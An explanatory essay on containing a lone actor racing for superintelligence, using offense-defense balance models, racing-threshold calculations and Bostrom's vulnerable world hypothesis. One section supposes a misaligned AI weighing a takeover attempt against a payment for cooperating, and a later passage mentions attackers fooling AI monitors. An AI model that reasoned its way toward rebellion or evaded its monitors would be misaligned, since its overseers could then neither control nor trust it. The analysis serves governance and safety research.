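# Offense-Defense Balance and Whether a Risk-Averse Majority Can Contain a Lone AI Racer

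## Why most actors would settle for a share and one might not

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, chiefly in the United States and China, and their governments care a great deal about who gets there first. Many researchers expect such AI to make the world vastly richer, since it could do most human labor, including scientific research, at little cost. Many also fear that it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals combined. An actor near the front of the field can therefore either agree with the others on how to divide the new wealth or race to take everything.

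Most actors have good reason to accept a share, but a single refusal may spoil the arrangement for the rest. The actors that accept shares form the coalition. The holdout, or lone racer, is the state, company or AI system that refuses and races for dominance. Containment means keeping the holdout's chance of winning so low that racing is not worthwhile, or that the race fails if the holdout tries anyway. The coalition's ability to do this depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs, relative to the defender, to reach a given degree of success in a given kind of conflict.

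In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a "Plan A" under which the United States and China would agree to slow AI development. Even with this slowdown, the plan would involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year", with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Both countries would still have enormous gains to divide.

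### The argument from abundance

Eric Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian goal alignment*, argued that abundance itself should make competition less intense. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler starts with two actors who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses, and then lets the stock grow. He scores outcomes by the logarithm of resources, a common way to express diminishing returns, in which every doubling counts the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

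If the stock grows by half, an equal split gives each actor 1.5 times what it had. An actor that grabs 90% of the total has 2.7 times what it had, and the other is left with less than a third of its old holding. On the log scale, the grab more than doubles the winner's gain, from 0.41 to 0.99. If the stock grows a thousandfold, an equal split multiplies each holding by 1,000 and a 90% grab multiplies the winner's by 1,800. The grab then adds less than a tenth to the winner's gain on the log scale, raising it from 6.9 to 7.5, and the actor with the remaining 10% still has 200 times what it had.

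Pursuing that small extra gain risks a fight. An actor that tries to take everything gives all the others a reason to resist, and the resulting war could destroy what they hoped to divide. Drexler said "Greed brings risk" in a 2018 talk and argued that, once an actor accounts for that risk, trying to grab everything has negative value.

On a log scale, moving from half to nine tenths of the total is worth 0.59, however large the total is. Growth therefore makes the rest of the gain much bigger without reducing the reward for taking a larger share. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler observes that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million, so the logarithm understates how fast appetite fades when people judge the prospect from their present position. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument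 depend on a single decision made before the growth. If states renegotiate every few years, each time from a richer starting point, the pull toward a larger share could return at every round.

Another of Drexler's reservations is that some people value status, which is relative. He thinks abundance eases this problem somewhat, because the rich can stay proportionally richer while everyone lives well. He also calls the desire for power over others "problematic" and connects it to security, arguing that people object to a rival's wealth largely because the rival may use it against them. He answers that defense can be made stable even between unequal parties, but leaves this claim for further investigation.

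Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) were more hopeful about power. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, they thought it plausible that typical individuals have diminishing returns in power as well as in wealth. They suggested that most people would much rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Since nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, actors with these preferences should welcome something like an insurance scheme that spreads the gains. However, the example concerns ordinary individuals, and the people who run states and AI companies may have atypical preferences about power.

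### When racing pays

An actor's attitude to risk follows from how it values additional resources. A risk-averse actor values each additional unit less than the last, so it prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average payoff. A risk-neutral actor values resources in proportion to their quantity, so it judges gambles only by their average payoff. An expansionist actor wants dominance for its own sake and values resources mainly as a means to it.

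A simple test tells when an actor with any of these attitudes will race. Let p be its chance of winning, and let u stand for the value it puts on an outcome. It races if

p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose) > u(share)

or, after rearrangement, if p is greater than [u(share) − u(lose)] / [u(win) − u(lose)].

An example with invented numbers shows how much an actor's attitude to risk matters, though nobody has measured the real values. Suppose total resources are 1,000, the winner takes everything, and the loser is left with 1. An actor with logarithmic utility that is offered a share of 500 races only if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 90%. If the offer is 100, it races above about 67%. A risk-neutral actor races above about 50% when offered 500 and above about 10% when offered 100.

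Abundance makes the log-utility actor less willing to race, as Drexler hoped. If offered half of a total of 10, it would race only if its chance of winning exceeded 70%. With a total of a million, that threshold rises to 95%. The risk-neutral actor's threshold stays near 50% throughout, so making the world richer does almost nothing to deter it from racing.

The thresholds also depend on what defeat means:

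| Losing leaves the actor with | Log utility, offer of 500 | Log utility, offer of 100 | Risk-neutral, offer of 500 | Risk-neutral, offer of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 50% | 49% | 9% |
| 1 | 90% | 67% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

A harsher defeat is a stronger deterrent to a risk-averse actor but barely affects a risk-neutral one, because on a scale of 1,000 the difference between keeping 10 and keeping almost nothing is small. A risk-neutral state would be easier to deter if it counted its own destruction as a huge loss, and not merely as an absence of resources. A milder defeat deters a risk-averse actor less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which includes a model of states deciding whether to race, acknowledges that states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. When the model accounts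 for this preference, defection becomes somewhat more tempting in some cases.

These figures all depend on the holdout believing the offer. If it thinks there is only a 70% chance that the coalition will keep its promise, and expects to end up with 1 otherwise, the log-utility actor's threshold for an offer of 500 falls from 90% to 63%. A coalition known for breaking its word therefore has to compensate in some other way.

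So the coalition can work on the holdout's chance of winning, or it can make a larger and more believable offer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examined what a larger offer would achieve. Two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and deployment may cause a catastrophe that ruins them both. Because the ruin falls on leader and follower alike, it drops out when each compares leading with following, and what drives the rush is the gap between the winner's prize and the follower's. An equal split closes that gap and ends the rush. The smallest follower's share that delays deployment until it is worthwhile for both rivals together is

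S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

where π is the chance that deployment is safe, D the cost of ruin to each rival and I the cost of the investment. If the expected ruin, (1 − π)D, is ten times the investment, the follower must get about 48% of the prize. Tan's players value the prize in proportion to its size, so the result agrees with the risk-neutral columns above: at even odds, such an actor wants about half.

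An actor may also race without being drawn to risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a region of the model called Subversion, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning even if it pauses. The trailing state sees a small chance to overtake and races alone. To make that choice, it only has to see catastrophe as a small enough loss. Roussel and colleagues also found that a mutual pause is stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller. Strong defense would reduce that advantage, because coming first is worth less if the coalition can protect itself even from a rival with better AI.

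Neither lever works on an expansionist. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security in an arms race as its own capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a positive "rivalry coefficient". If the coefficient is one, an equal split is worth zero whether each side has half a unit or 500, so a thousandfold growth in the total leaves such an actor just as dissatisfied as before. In the limiting case, an actor counts everything short of dominance as defeat, so u(share) equals u(lose), the threshold is zero, and the actor will race however small its chance of winning.

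If an actor won't settle for a share, the coalition can only prevent it from winning. Offering a share might even backfire, since a patient expansionist could accept it for now, use it for AI development and race later from a better position. Containment therefore has to make racing fail as well as make it unattractive.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

The same reasoning applies when the potential racer is an AI system. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources, its developers must promise it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Forethought sees little hope in such a bargain because the promised share is absurdly large, the AI might not believe the promise, and an AI with that much wealth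 might soon be able to seize the rest.

Forethought recommends training AIs to have a different utility function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of risk aversion. Utility stays below 1 however large w gets. Suppose α = 0.01 and the AI sees a 51% chance that humans will honor their offer. Rebellion with a 50% chance of success has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1, while cooperation for a payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation is the better choice once x passes 100 × ln 51, and Forethought puts the necessary offer at about $394, or roughly ten cents a day if the AI discounts future income at 10% a year. An AI with α ten thousand times smaller would require about $3.94 million, which is still trivial next to half the universe.

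A small payment is enough only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. An AI that is nearly certain of winning will rebel whatever the offer, because with this utility function no payment can make up for the difference in odds. Even a very risk-averse actor will therefore settle only while containment keeps its chances of winning down.

A coalition also cannot choose a rival government's attitude to risk, though a developer might hope to choose its own AI's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports early experimental evidence that training a model toward a described character can instill risk aversion that carries over to unfamiliar settings. The models had only 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the study leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough that paying a model would secure its cooperation. The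 largest gap is between laboratory bets and a real chance at world domination, which Forethought acknowledges nobody can safely use in training.

### Who the holdout might be

A government might race because its leaders want supremacy, but it might equally race out of distrust. Tan gives the case of an actor that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This actor has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference it perceives in the chances of safe deployment, so it races harder the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Such a state could be very afraid of AI and still reject a settlement, and a bigger share of the wealth would do little to ease its fear.

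Among companies, the one most likely to refuse to settle for a share may be one that is not currently winning. Bostrom and colleagues note in a footnote that some actors will "gamble big", and that an upstart with a lucky bet could overtake even the best-diversified incumbents. The firm's investors can lose only what they put in, while a failed gamble with superintelligence would harm everyone. Voluntary restraint makes the problem worse. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if only the companies most worried about AI agree to pause, the least worried gain relative influence. States that stay outside a pause gain in the same way.

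Another possible actor is a misaligned AI, which could act alone or through a company or state that believes it is in charge. For AI, there are at least some measurements of attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, to find the sure payment at which each model was indifferent. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it was 7.57 tokens, a clear sign of risk aversion. For GPT-5.6 it was 9.49, which they count as perfect risk neutrality. Newer models generally came closer to choosing by expected value, and many gave little weight to what the payoffs were or whether legal constraints applied.

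Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with more risk aversion and more attention to context, and Opus 5.5 went further, very often refusing to choose. Developers can evidently build capable models that do not drift toward risk neutrality. Still, if a risk-neutral model were misaligned, it would be the kind of holdout that demands half the universe. It is uncertain how well answers about token lotteries predict behavior. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, whereas a bid for power would more likely offer a small chance of an enormous prize.

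## How the balance between attack and defense is measured

The political scientist Robert Jervis set the terms of the modern debate in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) ranks that article among the most influential of the previous 25 years in international relations. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so states that only want to keep what they have can end up arming against each other. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

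Offense has the advantage when defeating a rival's army and seizing its land is easier than holding one's own. Some weapons are easy to classify as offensive or defensive. A fort is defensive because it cannot cross a border. Others are very hard to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive but covered its advancing troops. If offense has the advantage and the two kinds of weapons look alike, even peaceful states have to arm like aggressors, and striking first may be their safest choice. If defense has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart, peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone and can recognize an aggressor by the weapons it buys.

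Whether offense or defense has the advantage determines how much protection the coalition gets for its money when containing a holdout. How easily offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones determines how much warning it gets. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart, since software that finds flaws in code is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them. A holdout that accepts a share while preparing to race could therefore look much like any other developer.

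Jervis's idea of advantage combined two questions: whether a dollar spent on defense offsets more or less than a dollar spent on attack, and whether striking first with existing forces is an advantage. Later scholars mostly treated first-strike advantage as a separate concept and used "offense-defense balance" only for the comparison of spending.

### From a comparison to a ratio

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, made this comparison exact with a contest success function, which economists use to study conflict. The function F(A, D) gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Success might mean the probability of victory, the area of captured land or the number of usable software flaws. Investment might mean money, military capability or the welfare a state gives up by investing.

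The next step is to choose a level of success, S*, that would count as enough for the attacker. The ratio for success is then

R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

The larger the ratio of the defender's spending to the minimum the attacker needs to spend, the easier the attack. If the defender spends $1 million and the attacker needs at least $3 million, the ratio is one third. If the attacker needs only $100,000, the ratio is 10.

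For the coalition, S* is the degree of success it cannot allow the holdout to reach. With D as the coalition's spending on defense and A as the holdout's spending on attack, containment holds while

D / A > R(D)

because the holdout is then spending less than the minimum it needs.

Suppose the coalition has 80% of all resources and the holdout puts its entire 20% into attack. If the coalition spends everything on defense, it outspends the holdout 4 to 1. If it spends only a fifth of its resources, or 16% of the total, the ratio falls to 0.8 to 1. The coalition needs to devote a quarter of its resources to defense just to match the holdout, which is a heavy burden for actors who joined the settlement to enjoy their wealth.

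In this inequality, D/A is the balance of power, at least in spending, and R(D) is the offense-defense balance. People often confuse the two. Jonathan Shimshoni had argued that technology does not determine the offense-defense balance because a creative military can nearly always engineer an offensive advantage. Fearon replied that Shimshoni was describing a high chance of winning, which may come from being stronger or cleverer than the enemy. The standard example is German tanks in the 1930s, which many writers take as proof that tanks favored offense. But in the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had tanks and knew how to use them, analysts considered the front between them defense-dominant.

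A holdout that discovers a better way to use AI would be in Germany's position. By Fearon's reasoning, it would have gained power, but the offense-defense balance might be unchanged once the coalition learned the same methods. The holdout could still win before the coalition catches up. In the inequality, the breakthrough makes containment harder by raising A if investment means capability, or R if investment means dollars.

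A simple contest function shows how large a margin the coalition might need. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, used one in which the attacker's chance of victory is

p = mA / (mA + D)

where m is the ratio of defending to attacking forces that makes the odds even. At m = 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's forces for an even chance. At m = 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's. Rearranging gives the margin that holds the attacker's chance at p:

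D/A = m(1 − p)/p

The following margins of coalition defense to holdout attack use the racing thresholds from the earlier example, where total resources were 1,000 and the loser kept 1.

| Holdout | Races if its chance exceeds | Margin needed at m = 1/3 | At m = 1 | At m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility, offered 500 | 90% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Log utility, offered 100 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
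| Risk-neutral, offered 500 | 50% | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Risk-neutral, offered 100 | 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |

When attack and defense are evenly matched (m = 1), a margin of 0.8 is enough to deter both risk-averse holdouts but neither risk-neutral one. A margin of 4 deters a risk-neutral holdout offered half, even at m = 3. At that margin, the same holdout offered a tenth would race unless defense had a clear advantage. A generous offer can therefore save the coalition a great deal of defense spending. No margin deters an expansionist who would race at any odds, and at m = 1 a margin of 4 still leaves it a 20% chance of winning.

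In this function only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so the result stays the same if both sides spend a thousand times more. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that real conflicts often don't work this way.

### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

A half-built border wall gives a defender much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an attacker can walk around it. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications before the Second World War, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have been better off if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

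Software behaves similarly. A "zero day" is a flaw that a program's developers and users do not know about, so an attacker can exploit it before anyone fixes it. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side, searching independently, finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses, which on average number

100 · x · (1 − x)

At x = 0.1 the attacker has 9 such flaws, at x = 0.5 it has 25, and at x = 0.9 it has 9 again. Early on, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so most of those the attacker finds are still open. As both search harder, the defender closes more of the flaws the attacker finds, and at x = 1 none are left open. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

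The coalition can search harder than the holdout, but its larger budget helps less than one might expect. In the paper's cyberattack model, the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until it has found them all. If there are 100 flaws and the coalition always searches four times as hard, the holdout's expected number of private flaws peaks at about six, when the coalition has found half of them, and falls below one only when the coalition has found about 96. At that point, the holdout still has roughly a 60% chance of having at least one. The coalition's task is easier if the holdout's attack needs several flaws. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, exploited four zero days in Windows. If the holdout also needed four, the coalition could bring the expected number below four by finding just over 80.

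Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion also favors the attacker when armies are small and the defender when they are large, though for a partly different reason. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border, while the attacker masses its own at a few points. Because defenders fight from behind cover, the attacker needs local superiority to break through, traditionally about 3 to 1, but only so many soldiers can usefully fit in one place. Small armies leave the border thinly held, so the attacker can overwhelm a point, but as both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold every point strongly enough that the attacker has no room to mass the numbers it needs.

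The Normandy landings fall somewhere in the middle of this range. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops over many possible sites. But Allied troops were already congested on Sword Beach, one of the five they used. If both armies had been far larger, Germany might have been able to hold all the likely beaches while the Allies had little room to land more men.

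Missile defense probably does not follow the pattern. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, the defender divides D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles. If each interceptor has probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has probability Q of hitting, the expected number of hits is

Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

With D/A fixed, ten times as many missiles means ten times as many hits. The defender would benefit from scale only if it could fill the sky with enough interceptors to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. A ship also has limited room to store and launch interceptors.

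The table compares the three models when both sides invest equally. The invasion column uses the paper's illustrative settings: ten points along the border, at most one unit of troops at each, and a 2 to 1 ratio needed to break through. The cyberattack column uses a system with ten flaws. The missile column uses an invented 70% success rate for interceptors and assumes that every missile that gets past them hits. The columns have different units, so only their trends can be compared.

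| Investment by each side | Invasion: troops that break through | Cyberattack: flaws only the attacker knows | Missiles: hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The invasion model turns in the defender's favor much sooner, because a point on the border is safe when the defender has half the maximum density there, whereas finding half of the flaws leaves the other half open. In the missile model the attacker's advantage keeps growing, though a rich coalition could keep up by adding interceptors. At four interceptors per missile, 100 missiles would produce 0.8 hits on average and 1,000 would produce about 8. Six interceptors per missile would bring the average for the larger attack back below one hit.

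From these cases Garfinkel and Dafoe draw four conditions that together are enough for growth to help the attacker first and the defender later. First, full defensive coverage of any one point must stop an attack there. Second, the defender must have the resources to cover every point fully. Third, until the defender does so, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Fourth, success at one point must be enough for some success overall, and the attacker must have no other way to succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern is plausible but far from certain for swarms of armed drones. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might fill the space around a target, which missiles could not do.

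The abundance that makes a settlement attractive also affects how well it can survive a holdout. If AI makes everyone a thousand times richer and nobody's share changes, a coalition with four times the holdout's resources still has four times as much, but the ratio it needs to contain the holdout may rise for a while before it falls. The most dangerous period could come after AI has made it easy to search for weaknesses but before the coalition has finished closing them.

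How long that period lasts depends partly on things the simple models leave out. The cyberattack model assumes that no new flaws appear, but real programmers add them all the time, so the coalition has to find flaws faster than its own developers create them. Using tools similar to the holdout's would help, because if both sides' AI systems tend to find the same flaws, the holdout has fewer that only it knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, though they leave open whether this would outweigh the early advantage that automation gives attackers. The coalition must also invest in defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whatever the scaling models predict. A coalition of thousands of companies and agencies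 will include some that invest close to nothing.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that heavy defensive spending eventually wins. It models an attacker whose AI can both launch stronger attacks and degrade the defender's deployed systems, and compares what one more unit of investment is worth to each side. The more defensive AI the defender deploys, the more the attacker gains from an additional unit, so a defender that starts with the advantage can lose it as its own investment grows. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stays fixed once the defender finds and repairs it. But if the coalition relies on AI monitors that an attacker can fool or disable, it may never achieve full coverage.

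### Many balances, and the strategies behind them

The political scientist Jack Levy concluded in 1984 that the offense-defense balance was too vague and broad a concept to be useful in theoretical work. His criticism has some merit, because writers have used the phrase to mean the ease of conquest, the features of particular weapons and the relative cost of forces. For computing, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds damage, vulnerability, coercion and inconvenience to the possible meanings, and concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. The choice of definition can also change the results. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents competed in hacking contests, and the gap between attack and defense was no longer statistically significant once a successful defense also had to keep the service running.

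The ratio for success avoids part of the problem because calculating it requires specifying who is attacking whom, by what means and with what aim. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance. This makes the concept usable, but it leaves the coalition with many balances to consider, any of which might be the one that matters.

The blog The Course Correct uses an invented example to explain why improving one of them may not be enough. Countryland must spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace spends to stop it. Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defense. Multiplying the two ratios of attack cost to defense cost, 3 × 1/6, gives a "compound" balance of 1/2. Because this is below one, each country does comparatively better by attacking, even though Countryland is at a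 disadvantage in both roles. If Countryland builds walls that make Nationplace's attack cost as much as Countryland's defense, the compound balance rises to 3 and both countries prefer to defend.

The walls also affect a third country, Stateground, which has secret biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls would keep the disease in, so Stateground can attack more safely. The essay tentatively combines the two conflicts by taking the geometric mean of their balances, but leaves the right method as an open question. An average seems wrong for containment, because the holdout chooses how to attack. If either kind of attack would be decisive, strong defenses on land do not make up for weak defenses against disease.

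The Course Correct concludes that strategy and geopolitics matter more than technology, and that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. Countryland, for instance, might have done better to ally with Stateground. Fearon had already shown how much depends on what states do with their weapons. Nuclear weapons favor defense when each side can hide enough of them to survive an attack and retaliate. The same weapons would favor whoever struck first if they were concentrated on bombers at exposed airfields. Fearon suggested assuming the best available strategies when judging a technology in general, and the strategies that states have actually adopted when judging a particular case. The coalition needs the second approach, because even a perfect defense will not stop anyone if the coalition has not built it.

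Including statecraft in the balance can also make the concept so broad that it explains nothing. Stephen Van Evera, a leading proponent of the theory, counted diplomacy as part of the balance, so that states joining together against an aggressor shifted it toward defense. Fearon objected that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. The objection matters here because the coalition is an alliance against an aggressor. Its members' unity should be counted only in D, on the left of the inequality, because counting it again in R would make containment look easier than it is.

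Even with a sound definition, forecasts of the balance have a poor record. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted it far toward defense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe separate qualitative changes, such as the first dreadnought battleships, from quantitative ones, such as the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them. They expect quantitative changes to be easier to predict, because a new kind of weapon usually brings new tactics that both sides learn by trial and error. Their scaling argument therefore applies better to AI that does familiar things in huge numbers than to inventions nobody has thought of, which are the main reason a superintelligent holdout would worry the coalition.

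### When more offense means less harm

Bressler and colleagues modeled two identical states, each of which chooses how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner of a war takes everything and never needs arms again, while the loser gets nothing. They found that welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, falls to its lowest point in the middle, and rises somewhat when offense has a large advantage.

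When defense is strong, a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other, until it can no longer afford deterrence and war breaks out. In war, states spend most when neither side has an advantage, because extra arms then change the odds most. With equal forces, the return on additional arms is proportional to m/(1 + m)², which is 0.25 at m = 1 but 0.09 at m = 9. As attack gains the advantage, who attacks matters more than who has the larger army, so states spend less on arms. Wars also end in fewer rounds of fighting. Bressler and colleagues give the example of ancient China, where better siege technology and military organization helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years and end more than two centuries of war.

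The right-hand side of the U should not reassure the coalition, because the welfare gain there comes from quick victory followed by lasting rule by one side, which containment is supposed to prevent. The states in the model are also risk-neutral, while risk-averse actors would give far more weight to the chance of elimination. The model has only two equal states, so there are no alliances to form or break. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, noting that governments have repeatedly started wars they expected to win quickly and then fought for years, as Japan did in China in 1937 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

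Another result from the model is more useful for containment. If war is costly enough, attacking never pays, even with certain victory. The condition is

c > γ/2 + δμ

where c is the winner's cost of war in each period, γ the value of the disputed issues, which the states split evenly in peace, μ the value of ruling the loser's territory and δ the weight each state gives to the future. Nuclear retaliation could satisfy this condition without any change in the offense-defense balance. So could a catastrophe that ruined the winner of an AI race, provided that the holdout believed in it.

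Fearon found that history also does not support a simple link between easy attack and frequent war. He judged the balance in each period by how its wars went. Between 1648 and 1789, wars were mostly long contests of attrition, a sign that defense dominated, yet they were frequent and bloody. Between 1815 and 1914, they were shorter and more decisive, but less frequent. Two other facts do fit the link. Major powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made defense, or at least deterrence, dominant, and neighboring states fight far more often than distant ones.

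Fearon's explanation is that a stronger offense widens the range of outcomes. When defense dominates, a ruler can fight over a border province with little fear of losing the capital. After Napoleon, war was more likely to put the regime at risk, and even greedy rulers were reluctant to take that risk. A cautious holdout, or one whose leaders care above all about staying in power, might hold back for the same reason. A risk-neutral holdout would not, since it does not care how widely the outcomes vary. The coalition's members are risk-averse, so where attack is easy, they could become the more reluctant side in any confrontation, including one they needed to win to keep the holdout contained.

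## When a single attacker is enough: the vulnerable world argument

A coalition can offset an attacker's advantage by spending more on defense, but only up to a point. If anyone could destroy a city for the price of a battery, defenders would have to outspend attackers by so much that no budget would be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether civilization could survive such an invention.

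Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

His main example imagines that an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to avoid the subject without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded students would have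 tried to guess the reason, and foreign scientists would have found the answer on their own. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, whether from hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

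- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Actors have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

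Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Where a lone racer fits

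The easy bomb is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. The more damage one attack can do, the less easy it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

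In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. The Cold War would have been like this if missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, because each side would have had good reason to fire first. In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. In Type-0, "surprising strangelets", everyone agrees to use a technology after weighing the risks, but it has a hidden flaw, as would have been the case if a physics experiment had converted the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

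Bostrom classes a race to superintelligence as Type-2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks. However, he assumes that Type-2a incentives would tempt most actors in the same position. He notes that it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear strike if only one in a million such actors would do it. Here, the coalition's members are not tempted to race, so the danger comes from one actor's unusual preferences, as it does with the easy bomb. The difference is that this actor has to be among the few powerful enough to act on them.

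This makes the number of capable actors very important. Suppose each has a 1% chance of racing no matter what the coalition offers. The chance that at least one will race is about 10% with ten capable actors and 63% with a hundred. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this number will grow. If developers learn to make AI follow its user's intentions and nobody stops the spread, more and more AIs will be capable of improving themselves. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than AI escaping control. On this view, a perfectly obedient AI could still bring the world closer to the easy bomb.

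Containment would not help with a Type-0 vulnerability. A cautious and united coalition could itself build an AI whose danger everyone had missed.

### Policing, governance and their dangers

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping invention altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favors slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which can at least give the world more time.

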